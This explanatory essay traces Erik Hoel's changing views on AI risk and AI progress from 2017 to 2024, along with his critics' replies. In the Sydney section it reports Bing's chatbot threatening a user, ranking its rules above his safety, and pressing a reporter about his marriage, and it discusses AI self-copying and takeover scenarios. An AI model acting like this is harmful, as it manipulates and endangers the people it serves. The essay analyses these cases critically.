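# Erik Hoel on AI: his warnings of danger and his doubts about progress

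## Who is Erik Hoel, and why did he first think the danger was overblown?

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist and novelist who writes a newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory is a proposed way to calculate how conscious a system is from how its parts affect one another. Hoel has also researched causal emergence, the idea that causes and effects in a system can be stronger at a large scale than among its smallest parts. His novel *The Revelations* (2021) is a murder mystery set among young consciousness researchers.

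Hoel has publicly changed his position on AI several times. In 2017 he called the danger from superintelligent machines overblown. In 2021 he asked for a ban on human-like AI, and in February 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened its users, he wrote that it was time to panic. Late in 2024 he argued that progress had stalled, and in September 2026 he was calling for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines".

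A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, trained to predict text. Once trained, it can answer questions, write and reason in words. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can think and reason across a very wide range of subjects, much as a human can. Superintelligence means an AI far more intelligent than any human. Hoel distinguished the two in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* (2023), noting that every superintelligence would be an AGI, but an AGI could be less intelligent than a human. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future.

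### The 2017 essay

Hoel published the essay in July 2017 on a blog that no longer exists, and he keeps an updated copy in The Intrinsic Perspective. He took up an argument that the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had made in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired. Kelly argued, among other things, that intelligence is not a single dimension and that neither humans nor AIs have general-purpose minds.

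Hoel argued against a runaway scenario in which a machine slightly smarter than us builds one smarter than itself, that one does the same, and before long humans are to the machines what ants are to humans. Part of his complaint was about priorities. Elon Musk had said in 2014 that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. Hoel replied that nuclear war had nearly happened several times, while the AI danger was hypothetical and rested on many unproven assumptions. He thought anyone who ranked AI so high needed very strong arguments.

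He traced the disagreement to two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is one quantity, with rocks at the bottom and something close to omniscience at the top. His example was a diagram in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that runs from mice to Einstein to a self-improving AI. In the "evolutionary" picture, which Hoel held, intelligence is adaptation to a small part of the space of possible problems. Many intelligences then live side by side, like the species on Darwin's "tangled bank", with one AI flying planes and another filtering spam.

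Hoel disagreed with his ally Kelly, who had said that nobody agrees on a definition of general intelligence. He thought IQ works well enough for people, and for anything stranger he used the definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed. It adds up an agent's performance on every possible problem, giving simpler problems more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program that specifies a problem halves its weight. On this definition, a superintelligence is an agent with an extremely high total. Hoel said Einstein would do badly on this scale, since most possible problems resemble spotting which two pixels on a television screen have the same colour.

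A superintelligence can be defined, but Hoel denied that anyone could build one. He drew on the no free lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another, so no algorithm does better than the rest across all problems. Hoel knew that the theorem has limited reach because it covers all possible problems regardless of how likely each one is. He therefore proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle", under which getting better at some things makes a system worse at others, whether in evolution, engineering or intelligence.

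He supported the principle mainly with an analogy to an organism that is fitter in every environment than the species now best suited to it. It would have to stand heat better than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its toughness), and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but it couldn't exist. Hoel likewise argued that no single brain or network will play perfect Go, pick out the matching pixels, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and also plan world domination.

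Hoel knew from his doctoral work how hard it is to make a large system work as a unified whole, let alone perform many functions. Networks of that period that were trained on one task did poorly on others. He had also heard a talk by Julian Togelius, who builds AIs that play computer games. In Togelius's results, no program did well across the full set of games, even though the games were fairly similar. Hoel expected specialists to outcompete any passable generalist that did appear.

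### What the theorem rules out

A toy example illustrates the theorem. Two boxes, A and B, each hold a 0 or a 1, and you want to find a 1 on your first try. There are four equally likely cases: neither box holds a 1, only A does, only B does, or both do. Opening A first finds a 1 in two of the cases, as does opening B first, so neither strategy is better.

If we remove the case where only B holds a 1, three cases are left, and A wins by two to one. A single fact about which situations can occur is enough to give A the advantage. The real world is full of such facts, and an agent that learns them can beat one that doesn't on nearly every problem it will ever meet. The theorem still holds, but neither agent will face the problems that would make them equal overall.

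Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI alignment research, worked through a richer version in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had used the theorem much as Hoel did. Yudkowsky's example was a coin of unknown bias. Someone who treats every sequence of flips as equally likely will still give even odds on the next flip after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession uses the past flips to estimate the next one. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. A rule that always puts the chance at 73% is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule handles coins of any bias and loses little accuracy in exchange. It nearly matches the 73% rule on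 that rule's ideal coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it does only slightly worse than even odds if the coin is fair.

The definition of intelligence Hoel uses, from Legg and Hutter, doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions. It gives simple problems more weight, and with unequal weights the theorem no longer implies that all agents score the same. That leaves the looser principle, which rests mostly on the comparison with organisms.

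### Where the trade-offs begin

The blogger Kaura criticized that comparison in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepted that nothing can be best at everything but denied that humans are anywhere near the limit. Our brains have to run on little energy and fit through a birth canal, and their neurons are already close to the size below which they start to misfire at random. Much of what brains do well serves metabolism, reproduction and getting along with other people, and a machine could give all of that up for better reasoning. Kaura also pointed out that human mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. If they mostly competed, people with good memories would tend to be worse at something else.

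Kaura thought human civilisation came fairly close to being the impossible organism. Tardigrades may survive disasters that we won't, but people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to. Kaura also rejected the hope that specialists would keep a generalist in check. Somebody has to decide which specialists to build and make sense of what they produce, and a capable generalist would be better at that than we are.

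One of Kaura's commenters defended part of Hoel's argument. If minds have to be complicated assemblies of specialised parts, the commenter argued, then progress comes part by part, and a sudden leap by one machine becomes less likely. The commenter still granted that machines would overtake humans. On this reading, the principle affects how fast the change happens and how many AIs take part in it.

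Readers of The Intrinsic Perspective asked how high the limit on intelligence is. Humans outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the no free lunch theorem. Speed also has a limit, the speed of light, but a machine can stay far below it and still be very fast by human standards. One commenter suggested that there may be no single best intelligence, only a large class of equally good ones with different strengths, all possibly far above ours.

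Hoel answered that his critics were strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and calling it a universal tool. A reader replied that a computer doesn't need its tools attached in advance, because it can write itself a chess program when it needs to play chess. Hoel also distinguished superhuman intelligence, which Einstein had relative to most people, from superintelligence, which he described as an omniscient genie. That distinction concedes a lot, because the case for danger requires only a machine that beats people at whatever keeps them in charge. Nothing in the 2017 essay shows that such a machine is impossible.

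He did have a separate argument against that lesser threat. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, a companion essay in the newsletter, he said he wouldn't worry even about an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do. If it had only a king and pawns at chess, a casual player like Hoel would beat it. If it started a game of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, thirty seconds late, great human players would probably beat it consistently. A lone machine setting out to conquer the world would start much further behind than that, with poor information, against all of humanity. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the AI would start at such a disadvantage. One reader thought it more likely that people would hand over control, passing one decision after another to an AI because it decided better, which would give the AI most of the advantages.

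### How he gave the argument up

Hoel added an afterword to the updated 2017 essay. He stood by his principle and still thought true superintelligence was impossible. But he now saw early hints of AGI and expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime. He also conceded that single agents could do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules.

The afterword is undated, but the updated text cites an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that appeared in The New Yorker on 31 March 2021, according to Jetse de Vries's *Until Its Time Comes*. A post on the Australian blog Club Troppo, *Why AI isn’t coming for us any time soon*, quoted Hoel's essay approvingly on 27 May 2022. The afterword most likely dates from the fourteen months in between. De Vries's *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* dates Hoel's call for a ban to 30 June 2021. If these dates are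 right, less than a year separates that call from his statement that the machine Bostrom feared could not exist. A person can hold both views, since human-level AI might be worth banning even if that machine is impossible.

By mid-2022 the argument among researchers had moved to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) described an email debate in which the psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. Later that year Hoel strongly disagreed with that view in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, criticizing mainly Marcus and, to a lesser extent, Hofstadter. Looking back in 2023, he wrote that Pinker had also underestimated the technology.

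His evidence was the range of tasks AI could now do, a breadth his principle had made doubtful. Google DeepMind's Gato used one network with the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Google's PaLM did surprisingly well against average people on many language tasks. Hoel noticed that those people could search the internet and take hours, while the model answered almost instantly from memory. Another Google model, Minerva, had raised the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 7% to over 50%. Marcus had written in 2012 that such systems would struggle with cause and effect, abstract ideas like "sibling" and logical inference. Hoel said they could now do all of this, though not as well as the best humans, and he saw no sign that the gains from making models bigger were running out.

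He also thought the critics misread failure. We learn something about a person's mind from a stupid answer, because people usually try to get it right the first time. But a model can produce ten answers in a few seconds, and Hoel counted it as a success if three were good. (In 2024 he was much less impressed by good answers picked out of many tries.) He worried that while critics kept measuring these systems against the human mind, companies kept building stranger and more capable ones, and the public was slow to take them seriously.

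Hoel retracted his no free lunch argument in February 2023, about a week after the Bing episode. He said that he had made it several months before Chollet did and that both of them had been wrong. The theorem had only ever served as an analogy, because its proof makes assumptions that don't hold in the real world. If the analogy were sound, narrow AI should have kept leaping ahead while anything resembling AGI lagged far behind. Instead, training on text prediction produced what Hoel called "beta-AGIs", which were better than people at a huge range of tasks, at least in speed and breadth. Since some of the first things anyone tried had worked, he concluded that the space of possible general intelligences must be large, and he found that alarming.

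The failed prediction defeats the 2017 argument as Hoel made it, but it is weaker evidence about how intelligent AI can become. A system that knows a little about everything shows that breadth is achievable, but not how much depth is. Hoel partly admitted this when he allowed that models might stay more general than any human without becoming more intelligent. He did not return to his no-win argument, but he could hardly have kept it. In 2017 he had ranked nuclear war well above AI as a danger. Now he wrote that an entity significantly more intelligent than any human would be more dangerous than the atom bomb, because atom bombs are a product of intelligence.

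## Why did he call for AI to be restricted?

Hoel first called for a ban on 30 June 2021, more than a year and a half before he retracted the no free lunch argument. His essay *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* takes its title from the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He wanted society to forbid strong AI, his term for general, human-like AI, but allow weak AI, which engineers build for particular tasks. He didn't count GPT-3 as strong AI, though he thought it might be getting close.

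### A moral ban

People who argue about dangerous technology often compare expected values, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hoel thought this couldn't settle the question of AI, because it is as easy to argue for a utopia of great hospitals and endless leisure as for a dystopia in which robots hunt people down. Suppose we score the utopia at +1,000 and the dystopia at −1,000. The total is +20 if the utopia has a 51% chance and −20 if it has a 49% chance, and nobody can estimate the chances that finely.

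Hoel proposed a moral rule instead. Most people object to human-animal hybrids without calculating costs and benefits, and he wanted them to see strong AI the same way, as an "abomination". He asked what anyone would do with strong AI other than keep robotic slaves. He also objected that developers would create failed minds, or "monsters", on the way to a working one.

One reader pointed out that opponents of embryonic stem cell research had used the same kind of argument. Another wondered whether we might have obligations to future artificial minds, as we do to future people. Hoel replied that such minds might be closer to insects than to mammals, and that he wasn't sure sentience was good in itself. A third reader saw nothing immoral in robotic slaves, since they would be machines, and a rule based on shared revulsion is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't feel it.

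The slavery argument also assumes that strong AI would be conscious. In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, an essay from spring 2022, Hoel gave a reason to restrict AI even if it isn't. He argued that intelligence can exist without consciousness, as in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rulebooks. A world run by such machines would contain intelligence but nobody to experience anything. Hoel said that we would owe these machines no moral consideration and should work to prevent them. But a lack of consciousness isn't enough reason to prevent a machine, since nobody objects to spam filters, which aren't conscious either. The argument also needs a principle that Hoel gives in the same essay, that humanity should stay human. His test was whether a future civilisation could still appreciate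 Shakespeare.

To enforce the ban, Hoel wanted companies to show that a new system was specialised, that it couldn't pass certain general tests, and that it wasn't conscious in the way humans are. In a reply four days later, de Vries asked how anyone could know this without building the system and testing it, and whether the company would have to kill the system if it passed the tests. The forbidden abilities might also be inseparable from the ones the company wanted. LLMs have made this objection stronger, because developers train them to predict text and find out afterwards what else they can do. A company could withhold a system that proved too general, but the kind of system Hoel wanted to prevent would already exist. His rule, read strictly, would also have banned ChatGPT.

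De Vries then estimated what people would lose under a ban. Traffic killed about 1.35 million people in 2016, so self-driving cars that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 135,000 lives a year. This example is weak against Hoel because his rule would allow self-driving cars, which are specialised systems. The objection is stronger for general systems, whose uses nobody can list in advance. One of Hoel's supporters answered that the benefits would still be available in a few centuries, but that would not help anyone alive now.

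De Vries also expected some states, such as North Korea, to refuse to sign and to build strong AI first. Hoel was more hopeful about bans. He told readers that disarmament agreements had greatly reduced nuclear arsenals and that no major state had a biological weapons programme, though any of them could easily start one. The second example is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. Hoel also argued that governments could regulate the biggest technology companies, because only they had the computing power and expertise to train very large models. This argument became central to his case in 2023.

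Another reader predicted that people would accept such a rule only once they were confident the danger was real. In February 2023, Hoel thought he could show them that it was.

### Sydney

That month Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users learned its internal name, Sydney, and began to post alarming conversations, many of which Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) collected in *AI #1*. After Marvin von Hagen published its hidden instructions, Sydney called him a potential threat and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. When someone wanted to see the second *Avatar* film, it insisted that the year was still 2022. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

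Hoel added more examples in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, published on 16 February. When asked for a short story, Sydney wrote one about itself going rogue and disappearing. It declined to answer whether it would permanently incapacitate a person to stop attacks on its instructions. Hoel admitted that Sydney's average output was banal and that he couldn't verify the screenshots.

Hoel was worried that Microsoft had released Sydney without anyone knowing what it might do, though he thought it lacked the coherence and intelligence to be a global threat. The year before, users of an image generator had come across a "demon" called Loab, and feeding its picture back in produced more and more horrific images. Hoel feared that the wrong prompt might set off something similar in a far more capable system. Such a system could also copy itself, so one escaped AI might soon become a million.

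The blogger Rohit Krishnan replied under the essay that a model trained on human conversations had reproduced human drama, and that this doesn't show it has intentions or can act on them. Another reader observed that AIs go mad in much of the writing about them, including science fiction, so a model that has learned it is an AI will sometimes predict deranged replies.

The Times transcript partly supports them. Hoel wrote a week later that Sydney had tried to break up the reporter's marriage without any prompting. But according to Mowshowitz, the reporter had asked Sydney about its "shadow self", coaxed it past several refusals, told it he was its friend and asked for a secret. Still, the reporter didn't ask it to keep bringing up his marriage, which it did until he ended the conversation.

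Mowshowitz also quoted John Wentworth, who argued that a threat in a chatbot's output is very little evidence of what the model will do. Wentworth would call it misalignment if the words harmed someone, or if the model had optimised them to cause harm. His argument is a good reason not to think that Sydney wanted to hurt people. It doesn't fully answer Hoel, because a system that is only playing a villain can do real damage once it can act outside a chat window. Still, Hoel's evidence supports the claim that a large company had released a model whose behaviour it could not predict, which is narrower than his title suggests.

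### Why he wanted people to panic

Hoel compared smarter machines with our own species. About 300,000 years ago there were nine human species, and only ours is left. He thought we had probably killed the others, though he said we might just have outcompeted them. He likened a company that builds AGI to a tribe of Neanderthals that invites *Homo sapiens* to share its fire and looks forward to better hunting. Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk, told Hoel in 2023 that this image made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. Roberts had stayed sceptical after interviewing Bostrom in 2014, and he said Hoel was the first person to alarm him about AI.

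The comparison is more alarming than conclusive. Researchers still dispute why those species died out, and those species needed the same food and land as we did, which an AI may not. But the comparison does illustrate that one species can disappear alongside a more capable one without anyone planning it.

Hoel placed AI third among the threats to humanity as a whole, after nuclear weapons and climate change. Each began with fears of a runaway process. People asked whether an atom bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and whether melting permafrost would turn Earth into Venus. With AI, the fear is of a machine that keeps improving itself. Hoel wasn't sure about any of these scenarios, but he thought the danger was real even if they were wrong. He took some comfort from how humanity had handled the first two threats. Countries have used only two nuclear bombs in war, and he cited an estimate of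 about 3°C of warming by 2100, which he thought humanity might muddle through. He considered this a passing grade on both, even if it was only a D.

A reader replied that this reassurance depends on having time to react. The reader argued that humanity could control nuclear weapons only because they did not set the atmosphere on fire, and that an AI that became superintelligent very quickly would leave no time for treaties.

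Hoel had little faith in alignment research as the solution. He compared it to trying to make a genie grant every wish exactly as you meant it. In *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, published the following week, he compared it to capturing carbon dioxide, which might one day help a great deal but is a bad thing to rely on. He added that, as far as he knew, alignment researchers had produced nothing important for the models then in use.

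That was wrong. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on the method for more than five years. Mowshowitz thought the most likely explanation for Sydney was the writer Gwern's guess that Microsoft had rushed it out without this step. If Gwern was right, the episode is evidence that alignment work was already making a difference. But the method rewards whatever looks good to the raters, so Hoel still had reason to doubt that it would work on a system smarter than they are.

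Hoel wanted activism. He argued that someone convinced in 1970 of the dangers of climate change could have listed many reasons why the world would never cooperate, but should have raised the alarm anyway, without waiting for a complete plan. He pointed to the activists who had thrown soup at a van Gogh, an act he hated seeing, and told his readers to throw some on OpenAI's doors. He also signed a petition to unplug Bing. In a footnote, he warned that violence is immoral and always backfires. When critics still called the essay incitement, he replied that campaigning against AI no more implies violence than campaigning for nuclear disarmament does.

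Hoel was willing to use many kinds of public unease, including worry that chatbots might be sentient. In the Bing essay he asked how sure anyone could be that Microsoft wasn't creating and killing a conscious being with every chat, and whether even a 1% chance was acceptable. A week later he said that LLMs are probably not conscious and that the question is irrelevant to safety, since an unconscious machine can be just as capable. The two statements are compatible, but the second makes the first look partly tactical. He told people who worried about Sydney's welfare that they, too, should want development to slow down.

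### What he wanted done

The second essay was more practical. Hoel wanted to slow down the research that makes AI more capable, by putting legal, political and social pressure on companies such as Google and Microsoft. He suggested keeping chatbots off the internet, or at least letting them read websites without writing to them. He also wanted companies to be legally responsible for what their models say. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Justice Neil Gorsuch had just suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that it would not protect text written by AI, and Hoel proposed that wealthy donors pay for a lawsuit to get a ruling. (The court decided the case before it that May without ruling on Section 230.)

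Hoel expected liability to make LLMs far less profitable, because they so often make things up, and he hoped this would slow companies down. But it might not, because companies that fear lawsuits over false answers have a strong reason to build more reliable models, and a more reliable model is also more capable.

He thought social pressure was already working and cited a safety statement that OpenAI published within days of the Bing episode. Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and fifty per day, which did not slow the development of stronger models. According to Mowshowitz, the limits would prevent the strangest conversations but make the chatbot less useful for research.

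Hoel rejected the argument that AI needs no restriction because an LLM is "just autocomplete". He replied that people can infer little about what a network ends up able to do from the goal used to train it. Evolution "merely" selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most of what people do has little to do with that. On EconTalk he described alien neurosurgeons who want to teach a child mathematics. The child gets half the answers right on a test. Without explaining anything, the aliens rewire the child's brain until every answer is correct, and the child then scores 80% on a new test. The rewiring has somehow instilled knowledge that nobody put there directly. The story shows how training on a narrow goal can produce broader abilities, but not how far those abilities will go.

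### Can a few companies be contained?

Hoel's plan depends on very few organisations being able to build advanced AI. He cited George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that the atom bomb would have changed the world very differently if it had been as cheap as an alarm clock instead of as costly as a battleship. Hoel thought AGI was more like the battleship and expected it to become more expensive. He estimated that ChatGPT cost around $600,000 a day to run, and he thought only a handful of companies had the data and staff to train such a model. He argued that these companies should be easier to control than nuclear weapons because companies such as Microsoft have no armies.

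He was unsure about China but not very worried. He said Chinese companies often reused techniques others had published, and he doubted they would make the next breakthrough. The Chinese government had shut down Bitcoin mining when it saw a threat to the currency, and it might shut down AGI research too if it found the systems hard to control.

One reader noticed a weakness in the comparison with the bomb. Nearly all the cost of AI is in training, and anyone who has the trained network can run it on normal server hardware.

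Several companies now publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download them. Paris-based Mistral has done this since 2023, and the Chinese company Alibaba does it with many of its Qwen models. In July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte. An ordinary laptop can't hold that in memory, but a university or a small company can rent machines that can. Open models can also come close to the leading models within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier.

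Hoel was right that training such models is very expensive. But capable developers now include firms in France and China, where American regulators have much less power. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading models. High costs keep small organisations from training the most advanced models, but these organisations can soon get slightly older ones. Unlike a warhead, a model can be downloaded, and regulators can't recall the file once thousands of people have copied it.

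Restrictions could still work at an earlier stage, when models are being trained. A former federal regulator who read Hoel's essay suggested controlling access to the computing clusters that companies use for training, since training is so expensive. That would now require at least the United States, China and the European Union to cooperate. Hoel wrote that not everyone on Earth needed to agree, which remains true, but he expected pressure on a few American companies to be enough.

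### What if progress stalled?

Hoel was unsure how fast AI would progress. In the second essay he called it plausible that LLMs would stall below the level of human experts, leaving companies with great search engines and mediocre AGIs. He thought this was probably one of the best outcomes. He also found it plausible that AI would race ahead of humans within a decade. On EconTalk in March he said models might be as intelligent as any living person by 2025 or 2030, but that he didn't know whether the problem would arrive in five years or fifty.

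Hoel thought a stall in AI progress would not remove the danger, because research would continue and a later wave of technology would surpass people if this one didn't. That is a good argument for taking the problem seriously at some point, but a weaker one for panicking in February 2023. His climate analogy suggests that early action is worthwhile even when the worst harm is decades away. But carbon dioxide builds up year after year, so every early cut helps, while early limits on LLMs would help in the same way only if LLMs lead to the systems he feared.

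## Why did he conclude in 2024 that AI progress had stalled?

In February 2023 Hoel hoped that LLMs would stall below the level of human experts, and by November 2024 he believed that they had. He made the case in *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, which was out by 15 November under an earlier title, *AI progress has plateaued at GPT-4 level*. Hoel granted that the best models had crept up to a "GPT-4.5ish" level since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but he saw nothing that deserved the name GPT-5.

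Hoel argued that scaling up pre-training no longer made models much more intelligent, and that test-time compute could not take its place. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building an LLM, in which developers train a network to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Scaling it up means training larger models on more data with more computing power. This had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, and many people in the industry expected more of it to produce AGI. Test-time compute is computing power that a model uses while answering, for example on longer reasoning or several drafts. OpenAI's o1, which the company previewed in September 2024, depends on it.

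### Two earlier doubts

Hoel's doubts were economic at first. In *Excuse me, but the industries AI is disrupting are not lucrative*, from December 2023, he noticed that models like GPT-4 were best at writing, digital art and help with programming. He thought this was because an AI gets good at whatever it has the most examples of. In his view, there are millions of examples of something mostly because people find it easy to produce, which also keeps it cheap. He called this the supply paradox.

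The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had calculated that a model could make a $100 illustration for a tenth of a cent. Hoel replied that illustrators earn so little that taking their work would not make anyone rich. In programming, he thought AI was only replacing Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. Stack Overflow had last sold for about $1.8 billion, while OpenAI was already worth $86 billion.

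Rohit Krishnan, who had also responded to the Bing essay, replied to Hoel in *Disruption starts at the margins, but doesn't stop there*. He argued that cheap production creates new demand, as it did for personal computers. He also argued that the amount of training data doesn't determine what a model is good at, since models were better at customer support than at short stories, despite having plenty of stories to learn from.

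Programming challenges Hoel's argument more than he acknowledged. The internet is full of free code, yet programmers are well paid because customers want code that meets their specific needs. Hoel answered that you still had to hire a programmer to use GPT-4. He had said that his argument wasn't about capabilities, but this answer depended on GPT-4 lacking one that later models might gain.

In *Recent AI failures are cracks in the magic*, from February 2024, he thought the economics looked even worse. The writer Ed Zitron had pointed out that much of what Microsoft, Google and Amazon invested in AI companies came back to them as payment for cloud computing. Hoel also listed some embarrassing failures: GPT-4 had spent a day producing gibberish, Google's Gemini refused to draw white men in almost any context, and OpenAI's video generator, Sora, got basic physics wrong. Only Sora's errors reveal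 much about the limits of the technology, because OpenAI traced the gibberish to a software bug and Gemini's refusals came from the way Google had set it up.

### The evidence for a plateau

Nine months later, Hoel had reports about Orion, the model OpenAI had reportedly meant to release as GPT-5. Employees had told The Information, a technology news site, that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better than earlier models at coding. Hoel wouldn't have given much weight to a few anonymous reports alone, but the investor Marc Andreessen and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the most influential believers in scaling, were now talking about a ceiling too. Sutskever had told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

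Sutskever's remark is weaker evidence because it suited his interests. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an essay Hoel quotes, that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals. Such a company would benefit if size stopped mattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had the opposite interest, posted "There is no wall", as ABS-CBN's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) reported.

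The reports about Orion are better evidence than either man's opinion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor believed the reports, but in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), which does not mention Hoel, they called it premature to declare scaling dead. A company might hold back a larger model because it is disappointing, because a training run spread over several data centres has failed, or because the model needs more fine-tuning.

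Hoel also pointed to the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU), a multiple-choice test in subjects from mathematics to law, on which he saw no significant progress since early 2023. But GPT-4 had already scored 86%, and researchers estimated in 2024 that about 6% of the questions contain errors, so scores had little room to rise. Models did improve on a harder test, a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model of June 2023 scored barely above chance, and in September 2024, two months before Hoel's essay, o1 became the first to outscore human experts, as Lovely later wrote in TIME's *Why AI progress is increasingly invisible*. Lovely had himself seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, but he retracted that view in *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*.

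Hoel also distrusted rising scores, because companies choose which results to publish and a model can become over-fitted to a benchmark, doing well on that test without being better at anything else. He quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought MMLU questions mostly tested memory. This undercuts Hoel's previous argument, because if a rising MMLU score is poor evidence of greater intelligence, so is a flat score of a stall in progress.

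Some of his other evidence was guesswork. He suspected that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were failed attempts at GPT-5, but OpenAI charged less for each than for the model before it, which suggests that the company was trying to make GPT-4 cheaper. He also thought OpenAI was holding back Sora because people would laugh at it. A reader replied that Sora was coming soon, and OpenAI released it on 9 December.

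To explain the stall, Hoel drew on an old criticism of LLMs, that perhaps they had never quite reasoned as people do and enormous amounts of text had hidden this. Now, he said, the companies had used most of the good text. In 2023 he had argued that dependence on plentiful data limited how much money AI could make, and he now thought it limited how intelligent AI could become. When a reader asked whether the problem was too little data or the fact that humans had written it, Hoel said he wasn't sure, but he suspected that more data would help less than people expected.

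Krishnan disagreed about the data in *Is AI hitting a wall?*, a December 2024 post on his blog Strange Loop Canon that does not mention Hoel. He listed sources that developers had hardly used, such as video, scientific measurements and records of how people do their jobs. Developers could also have models write new training data, he said. Hoel had dismissed this because models trained on their own output can deteriorate, and because he assumed the companies had already tried it without much success. Krishnan argued that some output can be tested. For example, a developer can run a program that a model has written, see whether it works, and train on the result.

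All this supports a fairly narrow claim, that pre-training was giving smaller returns than before. Lovely's first essay limited the slowdown to pre-training, and so did the Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*. Even Harold Godsoe, who quoted Hoel approvingly in *AIs falling asleep*, expected AI to keep improving in other ways, including through test-time compute. Hoel therefore had to show that test-time compute would disappoint before he could conclude that AI progress in general had stalled.

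### Is thinking longer just search?

He had some evidence that it would. According to OpenAI's own results, o1 was no better than earlier models at English and only slightly better at biology. It was also expensive. OpenAI had published a chart on which o1's score in a mathematics exam rose in a roughly straight line against test-time compute on a logarithmic scale, which meant that each similar gain in score required multiplying the compute.

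As an invented example, suppose a model scores 50% with $1 of computing, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points. Reaching 60% would cost $10, 70% would cost $100, 80% would cost $1,000 and 90% would cost $10,000. The last 10 points would therefore add $9,000 to the cost, compared with $9 for the first 10 extra points. Hoel quoted Lovely's comparison with fusion reactors, which people can build but not run economically.

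This objection assumes that prices won't fall. Lovely also wrote that the cost of running models had fallen almost a thousandfold in less than two years, and another fall of that size would cut the cost of the 80% score to $1. Pre-training had also required several times more computing power for each steady improvement, and the companies had kept paying for it.

Hoel believed that AI was going back to search, by which he meant trying many candidate answers and keeping the best. He thought this was more important than cost, and that people who worried about cost were missing it. Chess programs had beaten people by searching. In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by generating candidate solutions and searching through possible proof steps. Test-time compute looked similar to him, since a model could write several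 drafts and choose among them. So did test-time training, in which a model briefly adjusts its weights to suit the problem. Hoel called that a search through possible weights.

Hoel recalled a 1973 report in which the mathematician James Lighthill warned British research funders that search leads to a combinatorial explosion. If a problem offers 30 choices at every step, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten steps. Hoel thought Lighthill's prediction of AI's limits held up well until the arrival of deep learning, which uses large many-layered networks.

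Hoel argued that search lets a network make more attempts but doesn't make it more intelligent, so the results are still limited by the model you start with. He asked whether one Einstein or 1,000 undergraduates would be more likely to make a breakthrough in physics, and he chose Einstein. In 2022 he had been content with three good answers out of ten, but now he thought that picking out the good ones hid how little the models had improved.

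The bound is tighter when nothing can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts and a perfect checker spots the correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. If the model never finds the solution, more attempts don't help. Without a checker, the model might choose its most common answer, but if the answer it is most likely to give is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to be chosen.

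Real checkers fall in between. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Narayanan and colleagues studied a method that generates solutions until a checker accepts one. With a slightly imperfect checker, performance on a coding task often peaked after about ten attempts and then got worse, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to be accepted. This is good support for Hoel on methods that leave the model unchanged.

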